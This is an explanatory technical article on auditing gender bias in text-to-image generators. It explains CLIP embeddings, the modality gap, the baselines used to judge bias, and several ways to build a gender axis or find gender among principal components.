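# Measuring Demographic Bias in Text-to-Image Models: Gender Axes and Principal Components in CLIP Space

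## Portraits, embeddings and what counts as demographic bias

Text-to-image models produce a picture from a written description, called a prompt. A neutral prompt names a person or role but no gender, race or age. The picture still has to show a particular person, and over many pictures some kinds of people appear more often than others. Researchers call this skew demographic bias.

An auditor who has generated 200 portraits with the prompt "a photo of a doctor" would naturally start by counting the men and the women. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, did this for 20 occupations, using five prompt wordings, one of which was "a photo of a" plus the job. They made 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly downloadable generators. A face classifier labelled 76.4% of the images as men. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal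 Models*, Contreras (2025) found men in 61.0% of 965 images from 13 commercial generators, using an evaluation tool made by his own company. The share of men also depends on the prompt's wording. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), the generator Midjourney drew men in 82.1% of pictures when the prompt named the occupation, but in 65.7% when it described the work instead.

Counting assigns each portrait to one of two categories. The alternative is to turn each portrait into a list of numbers and find its position along a line. The line can run from "looks like a man" to "looks like a woman", as defined by words or labelled pictures, or it can follow the direction in which the portraits vary most (a principal component). To use either line, the auditor has to know where the numbers come from and what result would count as biased.

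### From prompt to picture

Current generators share three parts, according to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026). A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A large central network, the backbone, uses those numbers to turn random noise into a compressed picture. A decoder expands the compressed picture into pixels.

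In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model that bias researchers still use, the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a grid of numbers with 77 rows and 768 columns (*Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image generation*, 2025). Generation starts from random values drawn from a normal distribution. At each step, the backbone estimates how much of the current values is noise, once with the prompt and once with an empty text. The program combines the two estimates and subtracts the result from the current values. The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt counts in that combination. Gupta and Brown ran 30 such steps per image. Different starting values give different images, so one prompt can produce 200 different pictures of a doctor.

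Many newer systems first use a language model to rewrite a short request into a detailed prompt, which the Microsoft Lens Team (2026) calls standard practice in *Lens*. The rewriter can add a gender along with other details, and then the prompt that reaches the text encoder is no longer neutral. An auditor who wants to test the image model itself has to switch the rewriter off or record what it wrote.

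### CLIP, embeddings and directions

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a model that turns images and text into embeddings, or lists of several hundred numbers, but does not generate images. It has one encoder for images and one for text. Both produce embeddings of the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The space these embeddings share is called CLIP space.

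The comparison uses the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1, so their dot product equals their cosine similarity.

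OpenAI trained CLIP on hundreds of millions of images with their captions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, set out the procedure. From a batch of N images and N captions, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. For each image, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of

exp(s₁/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(s_N/τ)],

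where s₁ is the similarity to the right caption, the other s values are similarities to the wrong ones, and τ is a "temperature" that ends up at 0.01. A second loss does the same for each caption against all the images, and training uses the average of the two. With so low a temperature, small differences decide the matter. If the right caption scores 0.30 and a single wrong one 0.25, the fraction already comes to 0.993.

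A direction is a vector that represents a change rather than a thing. The standard way to get one is to subtract one embedding from another. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) did this in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2. They subtracted the text embedding of "a photo of an adult lion" from that of "a photo of lion cub", then rotated the image embedding of a lion photograph towards the difference. The pictures generated from the rotated embeddings changed gradually from the adult to the cub. *DOS* (2025) reports a similar result with text embeddings. Adding a direction from "desert" to "Arctic" to the summary embedding of the prompt "A camel" kept the camel and replaced the sand with an arctic scene.

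A portrait's projection score is the dot product of its embedding with a direction of length one, which gives the portrait's position along that direction. A gender axis is a direction chosen so that pictures or words presented as female score at one end and those presented as male score at the other.

### Three places to measure

An auditor can look for such a direction in the text encoder's output, inside the backbone, or in the CLIP embedding of the finished picture.

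If the text encoder places "doctor" closer to "man" than to "woman", the skew has entered before any picture is generated, but it may not carry through to the picture. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) reports that generators kept their image quality and fidelity to the prompt when the experimenters replaced the encoder's output with plain word embeddings tagged by position. The paper concludes that the image model does most of the language interpretation. If so, an unskewed text embedding is weak evidence that the pictures will be balanced.

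Researchers studying the backbone have mostly worked with h-space, the set of activations (the numbers a layer passes on) in the middle layer of a U-Net. A U-Net is a network that shrinks the picture through a series of layers and then expands it again. Researchers often treat h-space as the model's internal space of meanings. The activations change at every denoising step, so they must specify the step or range of steps to which a direction in h-space applies. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *i1* that most leading systems now use a transformer instead of a U-Net. A standard diffusion transformer has no narrow middle, so researchers have to choose which layer to study.

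An auditor can measure bias from the image files alone by running CLIP's image encoder on each of the 200 portraits, without examining the generator's internals. This is usually the only option for commercial systems offered solely through a web service. However, every score also reflects whatever biases CLIP has.

CLIP is used both as a component of image generators and as a separate tool for measuring bias in them, but newer generators depend on it less. Stable Diffusion 1.5 relied on CLIP's text encoder alone. According to Zeng and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 and HiDream-I1 combine several encoders, including the text model T5. FLUX.1 takes one summary embedding of the whole prompt from CLIP and detailed text features from T5, according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025).

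Documentation from 2025 and 2026 mostly describes image generators that use language models as text encoders. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) names Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) announcement describes an image transformer paired with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL, Microsoft's Lens uses OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, and i1 uses T5Gemma, a descendant of T5. A gender direction found in CLIP's text encoder therefore describes a component of Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not of Qwen-Image, although CLIP can still score the portraits that Qwen-Image produces.

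### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP places images and text in separate regions of the same space, so a photograph of a doctor does not land near the words "a photo of a doctor". Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 images and their captions on a sphere of radius 1 and found that the average image embedding and the average caption embedding were 0.82 apart. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports average cosine similarities of around 0.3 between two images or two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) found that a flat boundary separates prompts from pictures, so the two groups do not overlap.

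CLIP works despite this gap because its loss depends on whether an image's true caption scores higher than the other captions, which it can do even if its embedding is far from the image's. Researchers still dispute why training leaves the gap open. Liang and colleagues traced it to the encoders' random initial weights, which make each encoder produce a narrow cone of embeddings pointing in a different direction. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested this by giving two encoders identical starting weights and training them on pairs of altered handwritten digits. A gap still opened at low temperature, which suggests that the starting weights are not the whole explanation and that the loss plays a part.

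For an auditor the question is what the gap does to a text-defined axis, a gender axis computed from phrases and then applied to pictures. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, use a simple model in which every embedding is the centre of its own cloud plus an offset for its content:

image = μ_img + v_image,  text = μ_text + v_text.

Subtracting the embedding of one phrase from that of another cancels μ_text, and what remains is a direction a. The score of a portrait is then

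a · image = a · v_image + a · μ_img.

The last term is the same for all 200 portraits, so it shifts every score equally without changing their order. The auditor can still say which portraits lie further towards the female end, or that the doctors as a group lie further towards the male end than the nurses. But the auditor cannot treat zero as the midpoint between male and female, so a doctor who scores +0.02 may still look like a man. The model applies to embeddings before CLIP scales them to length one, and the shift is only roughly constant for the scaled versions.

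Subtracting the average from each cloud of embeddings is the common fix, but it does not always help. Tokas and colleagues used CLIP text embeddings to estimate how much a classifier relied on particular concepts, then compared the estimates with a reference ranking. Without their other adjustment, subtracting the text average raised the rank correlation from 0.272 to 0.331 on everyday scenes but lowered it from 0.409 to 0.371 on celebrity faces.

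A separate weakness is that an axis built from one pair of phrases is sensitive to their wording. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, show a photograph for which CLIP's classification switches between dog and frog when "a photo of a" becomes "photograph of the". They prove that, under certain conditions, a larger modality gap makes such switches more likely.

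### Perceived gender

A person in a generated image has no identity or history, so an audit records perceived gender, which a viewer or classifier reads from hair, clothing, face and build. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) make the same point about the whole field in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, and found that only 6 of the 36 papers they reviewed went beyond two genders.

When gender is limited to two categories, people and software mostly agree on the label. Contreras compared his automated judge with a human rater on 140 images and found 96.4% agreement, and Gupta and Brown found 96% on 50 images that one of the authors checked. Both samples are small and had a single rater, and high agreement shows that the rater and the software read the cues the same way, not that they read them correctly. Most of the disagreements in Contreras's sample involved ambiguous cues,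 such as a hidden face, where the human was more willing to guess than the software. Projection scores can place such a portrait in the middle instead of forcing a label on it. But they still rely on a binary, because the axis runs between "woman" and "man", and a middling score could equally come from an androgynous face or a surgical mask.

### Rival standards of bias

Once an auditor knows the demographic mix of the portraits, whether that mix is biased depends on what it should have been. Researchers use at least three standards for what the mix should be.

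The first is equal shares of women and men in every occupation. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) applies it by testing 50 images per profession against a 1:1 ratio. The second is real-world shares, usually taken from labour statistics. The third is whether the pictures make the workforce's existing majority even larger. The example below applies all three to the 200 doctors, supposing that 60% of real doctors are men.

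| Portraits read as men | Against equal shares | Against real-world shares | Exaggerates the real majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (30%) | 20 points too few | 30 points too few | No, reverses it |
| 100 (50%) | Match | 10 points too few | No |
| 120 (60%) | 10 points too many | Match | No |
| 150 (75%) | 25 points too many | 15 points too many | Yes |

Real audits produce the same conflicts, so a report of amplification needs to state its baseline. In the occupations that Contreras classed as stereotypically male, men made up 93.0% of the pictures and on average 81.1% of the US workforce, so the pictures exaggerated the imbalance. In the stereotypically female occupations, men made up 22.5% of the pictures and 17.0% of the workforce. Those pictures are far from equal shares but on average slightly more balanced than the workforce, although the paper's summary describes amplified stereotypes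 in general. Gupta and Brown found that women are 74% of US teachers in their reference data but only 17% of the teachers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1. They report this reversal as an "amplification gap", their term for any difference from the workforce share. Smith and colleagues instead use "amplification" for a departure from the training data, and cite a study in which "engineer" produced about 10% women when the training images had 25%.

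The real-world standard also needs a reference figure, which is sometimes hard to find. Gupta and Brown set the female share of cleaners at 46% by averaging janitors, at about 29%, with housekeeping cleaners, at about 89%, but the prompt "cleaner" doesn't specify which job to show. An equal-shares standard avoids this problem, but it needs a moral argument for depicting an unequal profession as equal.

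Smith and colleagues reserve "bias" for the measured skew and "fairness" for the norm, and complain that most studies name an ideal without saying how large a departure from it is acceptable. Sample size limits how precisely an auditor can measure that departure. With 200 portraits and a true share near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 385 portraits.

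## How a gender axis is built

To score the 200 doctors, an auditor needs a direction that runs from male to female. There are six common ways to compute it, and each requires either a few phrases or a set of reference images labelled by gender. Researchers can also compare directions found by other means against this axis, as *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026) does.

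In the formulas below, a is the axis, and a higher score means further towards the female end. Several of the papers subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign. The formulas use ∝, meaning "points in the same direction as", because the auditor rescales every axis to length one before using it.

### Differences between phrases

The simplest axis is the difference between two text embeddings:

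a ∝ T("a photo of a woman") − T("a photo of a man").

*OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) used this kind of difference between two phrases' embeddings in its experiments on stereotypes in generated images. Before the difference is rescaled, its dot product with a portrait's embedding is the portrait's similarity to the first phrase minus its similarity to the second. Building the axis this way requires no labelled images.

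The subtraction gives a direction for any two phrases, even if they are not opposites. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) shows this for a closely related step, subtracting the average of two embeddings from each of them. The first becomes half the difference between them and the second becomes minus half that difference, so even synonyms end up pointing in exactly opposite directions. Being able to compute a woman–man axis is therefore not evidence that CLIP treats the two words as opposites.

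A single pair of phrases also brings in the side meanings of its words. The usual remedy is to average over several pairs. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) uses man/woman, him/her, he/she, male/female and boy/girl to score the gender associations of words:

a ∝ (1/5) Σᵢ [u(fᵢ) − u(mᵢ)],

where u(fᵢ) and u(mᵢ) are the embeddings of the female and male words in pair i, each scaled to length one. The scaling prevents words with long vectors from dominating. An auditor of portraits can average over wordings in the same way, such as "a portrait of a woman" and "a close-up photograph of a woman's face". Averaging weakens whatever is peculiar to one pair, but it keeps anything that all the pairs share, including shared stereotypes.

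Every text-defined axis relies on the assumption that the change from "man" to "woman" points in the same direction in text embeddings as in image embeddings. Dehdashtian and colleagues state this assumption and say that the axis becomes more accurate as text and image embeddings align. Subtraction removes the constant gap between the two sets of embeddings, but it cannot correct a difference in direction.

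There is some evidence that gender associations differ between CLIP's text and image encoders. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, ran association tests on the text and image embeddings separately. These tests measure whether, for example, "male" lies closer to "career" and "female" closer to "family". The gender–career association was significant in images. The gender–science association was large and significant in text, but in images it was small, not significant and of the opposite sign. An auditor therefore cannot infer CLIP's associations for images from its associations for text. The tests measure links between gender and other concepts, so they do not give the angle between a text-defined and an image-defined gender axis.

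The angle itself is easy to check with matched pictures. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) gives a formula, CLIP directional similarity, for comparing a change in the prompt with the resulting change in the picture:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(Iᵢ⁺ − Iᵢ⁻, T⁺ − T⁻).

Here T⁻ and T⁺ are the embeddings of the original and altered prompts, and Iᵢ⁻ and Iᵢ⁺ are those of the i-th pair of pictures. The paper applies this measure to prompts rewritten for fairness, with 100 pairs per profession, but the prompts could also be "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". The two pictures in a pair usually differ in pose and background as well, which lowers S even when the gender direction is the same in both encoders. Averaging the image differences before taking a single cosine reduces this problem.

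### Differences between groups of images

An image-defined axis avoids the question of alignment by using pictures on both sides:

a ∝ (mean embedding of the female images) − (mean embedding of the male images).

The labels can come from viewers, a classifier or prompts that name a gender. If they come from prompts, the auditor should check that the generated images match the prompts.

The weakness is that the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets. Suppose that 90% of the reference women are nurses and 10% are engineers, and that the men have the reverse mix. If gender and occupation simply add up in the embedding, the difference of means is

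(woman − man) + 0.8 × (nurse − engineer).

If the female pictures used to build the axis include more nurses than the male pictures, a portrait of a male nurse moves towards the female end because of his scrubs. Balancing the occupations in the two sets removes this effect. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* includes 128 Midjourney portraits that can be used for this, with one female and one male picture for each of 64 occupations. Subtracting within each occupation cancels what the two pictures have in common. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses features of text prompts and computes a separate male–female difference for each profession, on the view that the stereotyped shift between genders depends on the job.

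Matching images by occupation does not cancel differences that the generator introduces along with gender. If it gives the female lawyer softer light and a smile but not the male lawyer, both enter the axis. Style can also enter, because it varies with the prompt. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) found in *GLEaN* that clip art dominated Stable Diffusion XL's first pictures for "receptionist", and they removed the non-photographic images to keep that set comparable with the other 39. A reference set with many female receptionists and few male ones could associate clip art with the female end of the axis.

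### The first principal component of paired words

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues looked for a gender direction in word embeddings, five years before CLIP appeared. They used a word2vec model that had learned 300 numbers for each word from Google News articles. To find the direction, they used ten pairs of female and male words, including she/he, mother/father and Mary/John.

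The ten differences, such as grandmother − grandfather and gal − guy, were not parallel, though one might expect them to be roughly the same vector. They differed because words have other uses ("to man the station", "to grandfather a regulation"), each pair has its own associations, and word counts in any finite text are noisy.

The researchers also tested each pair on words suggested by crowdworkers, classifying a word as female if it lay closer to the pair's female word. With she/he, this was correct for 92% of words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and 89% of stereotyped words, such as "sewing". With Mary/John, it was correct for only 75% of the definitional words but 87% of the stereotyped ones. A pair can therefore be more accurate on stereotyped words than on words gendered by definition, which is a serious fault if it is meant to measure stereotyping.

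To combine the pairs, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a principal component. For each pair they first subtracted the average of its two words. If dᵢ is the difference between the female and the male word, this leaves +dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2. The first principal component of all these half-differences is the unit vector a that maximises

Σᵢ (a · dᵢ)².

The direction of the average difference maximises the same sum without the squares. The two directions nearly coincide when the pair differences are almost parallel. Otherwise, squaring gives more weight to pairs with long differences, and a pair that points backwards adds to the sum instead of reducing it. The squared formula also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, so someone has to check which end is female.

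Standard software for principal components first subtracts the average of its inputs. If an auditor gives it the ten differences directly, it removes their average, which is the shared gender direction the auditor wants. Subtracting each pair's average from its two members avoids this, because the resulting half-differences already average to zero.

In the word2vec data, the first component explained most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than it did for the same number of random vectors of the same length. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this component as the gender direction. Both "male" and "female" fell on its female side, with "female" farther from zero. Zero was therefore not a neutral midpoint here either, and a difference between text and images cannot be the cause, because word2vec represents only words.

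Tanjim, Singh and colleagues, in *Discovering and Mitigating Biases in CLIP-based Image Editing*, later carried the method over to CLIP's text embeddings. They computed several principal components g₁, g₂, … from gendered words and removed them from the embedding t of a prompt such as "a plumber":

t′ = t − Σₖ gₖ (t · gₖ)/‖gₖ‖².

They then edited portraits to depict 14 occupations, using 40 images for each, and measured how much a face classifier's gender scores changed after editing. For StyleCLIP with a generator trained on occupational portraits, removing the components reduced the average shift from 0.266 to 0.169. For InstructPix2Pix, an editor built on Stable Diffusion, the shift fell only from 0.351 to 0.290. A different method, which adjusted each picture to preserve the person's identity, reduced the InstructPix2Pix shift to 0.126, so the components evidently did not capture a good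 part of what made the editor change people's gender.

### The weights of a linear classifier

An auditor with labelled images can also train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and use its weight vector w as the gender axis. The classifier computes w · x + b for an image embedding x and labels the image "female" if the result is positive. Training adjusts w and the number b to label as many images correctly as possible. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between the two labels. A common choice of classifier is the support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary to leave a wide margin on both sides.

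The direction that best separates two groups is not always the direction in which they differ. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space*. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened some hand X-rays and changed parts of synthetic birds, then found each feature's true direction by comparing the same picture with and without it. SVM weights separated the two groups better, but the difference of means lay closer to the true direction in all 13 layers and all three datasets.

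A classifier uses every feature that helps it decide, including features unrelated to the concept that happen to cancel noise. The difference of means avoids this problem, but it does not remove confounds. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that both methods fit each concept in isolation, without accounting for other concepts that occur with it.

### Fisher's linear discriminant

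Fisher's linear discriminant shows how this noise-cancelling works, because it has an explicit formula. It chooses the direction with the largest ratio of the spread between the groups to the spread within them. For two groups the answer is

a ∝ S⁻¹(μ_f − μ_m),

where μ_f and μ_m are the mean embeddings of the female and male images. S is the within-group covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies inside the groups and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which pictures of the same gender already differ a lot.

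Suppose that two numbers describe each portrait. The first averages 1 higher for women than for men. The second is brightness, which has the same average in both groups. Within each group, each number has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The difference of means is then (1, 0), which gives brightness no weight. Fisher's direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). Much of the variation in the first number within each group is correlated with brightness, so subtracting brightness removes it and widens the gap between the groups from 1 to 1.67 standard deviations.

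This is an improvement as long as the doctors' portraits follow the same pattern as the reference images. If the generator brightens every doctor by one unit and leaves the first number unchanged, each doctor's score falls by 0.8 toward the male end of the axis. That is 80% of the average gap between men and women, even though only the lighting has changed.

Dividing by the within-group spread does not remove confounds either. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) proves this for a model with one genuine and one spurious feature. Whenever the spurious feature correlates positively with the label, Fisher's formula gives it weight in the same direction as the genuine feature. If the reference women appear in painterly pictures more often than the reference men do, a painterly style pushes a portrait's score towards the female end.

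There is a practical obstacle as well. With 200 reference images in two groups, the covariance matrix contains information about at most 198 directions, while a common version of CLIP has 768 coordinates. The matrix then has no inverse. *IsoAct* (2026), which applies the discriminant to CLIP embeddings, adds a small constant ρ to the diagonal:

a ∝ (S + ρI)⁻¹(μ_f − μ_m),

where I is the identity matrix. A very large ρ swamps S and returns the difference of means. The two methods also agree exactly if both groups vary equally in every direction, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) adds that with ρ included they become strongly correlated unless the spread is extremely uneven. An auditor who reports a Fisher axis should therefore report ρ too, since it decides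 how far the axis departs from the plain difference.

### Supervised principal component analysis

Dehdashtian and colleagues offer an image-defined alternative to their text axis in the appendix to *OASIS Uncovers*. They generate pictures from "A photo of a man" and "A photo of a woman", embed them with CLIP and look for the direction whose scores depend most strongly on the label. Their measure of dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n images it is, apart from a constant factor,

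HSIC = Tr(K_z H K_y H).

K_z is an n × n table of similarities between the images' scores. K_y is a table of similarities between their labels, for instance 1 if two labels match and 0 if they differ. The matrix H subtracts averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal. The result is large when images with similar scores tend to have the same label.

If the columns of Z are the image embeddings, the best direction is the leading eigenvector of

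M = Z H K_y H Zᵀ,

that is, the direction that M stretches the most. *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019), a tutorial, shows what happens without labels. K_y becomes the identity matrix, M becomes the ordinary covariance matrix (up to scale), and the method turns into standard principal component analysis.

With two labels, the method turns into something even simpler. Let y be a list with +1 for each female image and −1 for each male one. After centring, the table of matching labels equals ½ H y yᵀ H, so M = ½ (ZHy)(ZHy)ᵀ. A matrix of this form stretches only one direction, ZHy, and

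Z H y = (2 n_f n_m / n) × (μ_f − μ_m),

where n_f and n_m are the numbers of female and male images. This is the difference of means again, multiplied by a constant. For a binary gender label, then, linear supervised principal component analysis gives the same axis as plain subtraction and inherits the same confounds. An auditor who reports both has not confirmed one result with the other.

The method can also use labels with several categories, for which it returns more than one direction, or a numerical rating of how feminine a face looks. The appendix also describes a non-linear version that assigns one weight to each reference image. A portrait's score is then a weighted sum of its similarities to those images, so there is no single axis in CLIP space.

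Dehdashtian and colleagues consider the image-based direction more precise, but it takes more computation, and they used the text difference in their experiments. Whether this loses much precision depends on how well the text difference separates real images by gender.

### How well phrases sort faces

In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (October 2026), Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues compared text-defined axes with trained classifiers on the same photographs. They used 11,299 frontal pictures (5,353 labelled male and 5,946 labelled female) from Adience, a collection of smartphone photographs from Flickr. They tested three versions of CLIP on whole faces and on the eye region alone, with ten pairs of prompts for each.

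The zero-shot method, which needs no training images, averaged the ten prompts for each gender, used the difference between the averages as the axis, and classified each picture by the sign of its score. The "aligned" method used the same axis but replaced zero with a threshold chosen on training images. The researchers also trained linear SVMs on the ten prompt scores, on the image embeddings, or on both. They divided the data into five parts, keeping all photographs from an album in the same part, and tested on each part in turn.

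| CLIP version and region | Zero-shot | Aligned threshold | SVM on image embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, face | 95.54% | 95.87% | 95.77% |
| ViT-B/16, face | 94.06% | 93.95% | 94.01% |
| ResNet-50, face | 92.17% | 92.21% | 92.48% |
| ViT-L/14, eyes | 75.57% | 85.29% | 85.87% |
| ViT-B/16, eyes | 72.36% | 79.66% | 79.90% |
| ResNet-50, eyes | 64.59% | 76.39% | 76.25% |

For whole faces, the trained SVM beat the phrases by only 0.23 percentage points, even though it could choose any direction in ViT-L/14's 768-dimensional space. This gap is much smaller than the variation between test sets. On clear, frontal faces, text and image directions agree well enough for a few phrases to replace thousands of labelled photographs. No single prompt was best in every case, and averaging several prompts gave steadier results than relying on one.

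For eye crops, the threshold caused most of the gap in accuracy between men and women. With the threshold at zero, ViT-L/14 recognised 98.8% of the men but only 54.9% of the women, so an evenly split group would have appeared 72% male. Moving the threshold raised accuracy for women to 87.6% and lowered it for men to 82.5%. Low resolution was not the main cause, since CLIP recognised women better from whole faces shrunk to a quarter of their size than from full-size eye crops.

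A surgical mask also leaves little more than the eyes visible. The benchmark used crops, not masked faces, but an auditor of generated doctors should expect a similar shift and check the threshold on masked portraits, because the masks could cause an excess of "men" among the doctors.

CLIP also classifies gender well in generated images. Dehdashtian and colleagues hand-labelled the gender in 100 images of doctors from each of three generators, and CLIP's choice between the two gender descriptions matched their labels for 99% or 100% of each generator's images. They don't report separate figures for women and men, so the result is weaker evidence of CLIP's accuracy on whichever gender was rare in those sets.

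None of this proves that an axis contains only gender. Accuracy measures whether women mostly score above men, so an axis made partly of long hair, make-up and smiling would also do well wherever those features correlate with gender. An axis can also contain a feature that doesn't vary in the test images. Adience consists of photographs, so a painterly component would shift all their scores by about the same amount and reduce accuracy little, if at all. But in a set of 200 generated images of doctors, some painterly and some photographic, it would shift some scores more than others.

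## What principal components find in sets of generated images

All of these gender axes require someone to choose gender in advance and supply the phrases or labels. An auditor can also start from the 200 doctor images alone and find the directions in which they differ most, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA needs no labels, but the auditor has to work out afterwards what each direction means, and there may not be one for gender.

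### From embeddings to named components

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran PCA on the differences between paired words, which they had chosen for gender. Here the inputs are the embeddings of the portraits themselves, x₁ to xₙ. The auditor computes their average, μ, subtracts it from each embedding and forms a covariance matrix, as for Fisher's discriminant but over the whole set instead of within each gender:

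C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v that satisfy Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the portraits' scores along v. The component with the largest λ comes first, and each later component has the largest variance of any direction at right angles to the earlier ones. A component's share of the total variance is its λ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

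Suppose we describe each portrait by only two numbers, the brightness of the background and the softness of the focus. Brightness has a variance of 5, softness has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 2. The first component then points along (2, 1) and has a variance of 6, and the second points along (1, −2) and has a variance of 1. The first component accounts for 6/7, or 86%, of the total variance. It combines brightness and softness because the two rise together in these pictures, and neither component measures brightness alone.

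A portrait's score on component k is vₖ · (x − μ), so the average of the set scores zero. To name a component, the auditor sorts the portraits by score and compares the two ends. If one end shows women and the other shows men in otherwise similar pictures, "gender" is a reasonable name.

Subtracting the average embedding removes whatever the pictures have in common. In *CLIP2StyleGAN*, Femiani, Mitra and colleagues (2021) checked what 70,000 photographs of faces had in common. Their average embedding was most similar to CLIP's embeddings of "a picture of a" followed by words such as "person", "individual", "adult" and "headshot". These words describe the collection as a whole and don't help to tell one face from another.

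### The components depend on the images

Unlike a gender axis built from phrases, principal components change with the portraits the auditor analyzes, because the covariance matrix is computed only from those portraits' embeddings.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *LiteEmbed*, ran PCA on CLIP's text embeddings for a mixture of animals, vehicles and foods. The first component mostly separated broad categories. It placed the British Shorthair, a cat breed, far from "SUV", and placed two other cat breeds, the Maine Coon and the Bengal, close together. On the fourth component, differences within categories were larger and differences between categories were smaller. The researchers conclude that CLIP's text space is organised from coarse distinctions to fine ones. But the order must also depend on the list of words. A list of only cat breeds has no vehicles to separate, so some difference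 among cats has to come first. Similarly, an auditor who pools images of doctors, mechanics and chefs may find that the first component reflects clothing or workplace, even if gender would have come first among the doctors alone.

Two prompts can also give very different first components with the same generator and the same version of CLIP. *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* reports this for Stable Diffusion XL. For "a photo of a crane", the generator drew both birds and construction machines, and the first component separated the two, as a person would expect. For "a portrait of an elderly person", the first component mixed gender with realism and style, although a direction computed by another method followed gender closely.

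### Gender in sets of face photographs

Some earlier studies, all using faces in a standard format, found gender among the leading components. The approach goes back to eigenfaces, an early technique that applied PCA to aligned face images. According to *SEMASIA* (2026), the eigenface components corresponded to coarse identity and lighting.

Femiani and colleagues analysed the CLIP embeddings of the 70,000 photographs in FFHQ, a standard collection of faces, and of 100,000 faces generated by StyleGAN. StyleGAN is an older kind of generator, trained on FFHQ, that takes no text prompt. To name a component, their program averaged the embeddings of the 100 images that scored highest on it and searched for words whose CLIP text embeddings were close to that average.

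For the FFHQ photographs, the words for the first component included "granddaughter", "kids" and "smile", and those for the second included "women", "female" and "smile". The third was described by "Korean" and "Asian", and many later components were described by a mix of nationalities and jobs. Gender therefore came second, behind age, and was mixed with smiling. The researchers took unrelated words for the same component as a sign that it combined several attributes. They split the first component into "kids" and "smile" and the second into "women" and "smile", and used the separated directions to edit faces.

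The leading components also carried over from real to generated faces. The first components of the photographs and the StyleGAN faces had a cosine similarity of 0.988. The last components had a similarity of 0.050, so they were almost at right angles. Femiani and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN may not reproduce the rarer kinds of variation, or that the last components are mostly noise. An auditor can run a similar check by splitting the images of doctors into two random halves and computing the components of each. If a component changes completely between the halves, it isn't worth naming.

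Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, applied PCA to a diffusion model's internal activations. The model was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and produced faces without a prompt. They generated random faces and recorded the h-space activations at every denoising step, which in this model are 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 numbers per step. They ran PCA separately for each step, then joined the first components of all the steps into one direction, the second components into another, and so on. A joined direction has a single meaning only if the components keep the same order and sign from step to step.

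Haas and colleagues identified pose, smile, gender and age among the resulting directions by adding each one during generation and looking at how the face changed. The changes mainly affected the whole picture. Smiling was the only one they saw that affected just one part of the face, and they found no other local changes, such as closing the eyes.

### Does a uniform style explain it?

FFHQ and CelebA contain photographs of faces, usually centred and similar in size. Few of the images are paintings or drawings, so style accounts for little of the variance. The remaining differences include the person's age, gender, expression and pose. This uniformity plausibly helped gender reach the leading components.

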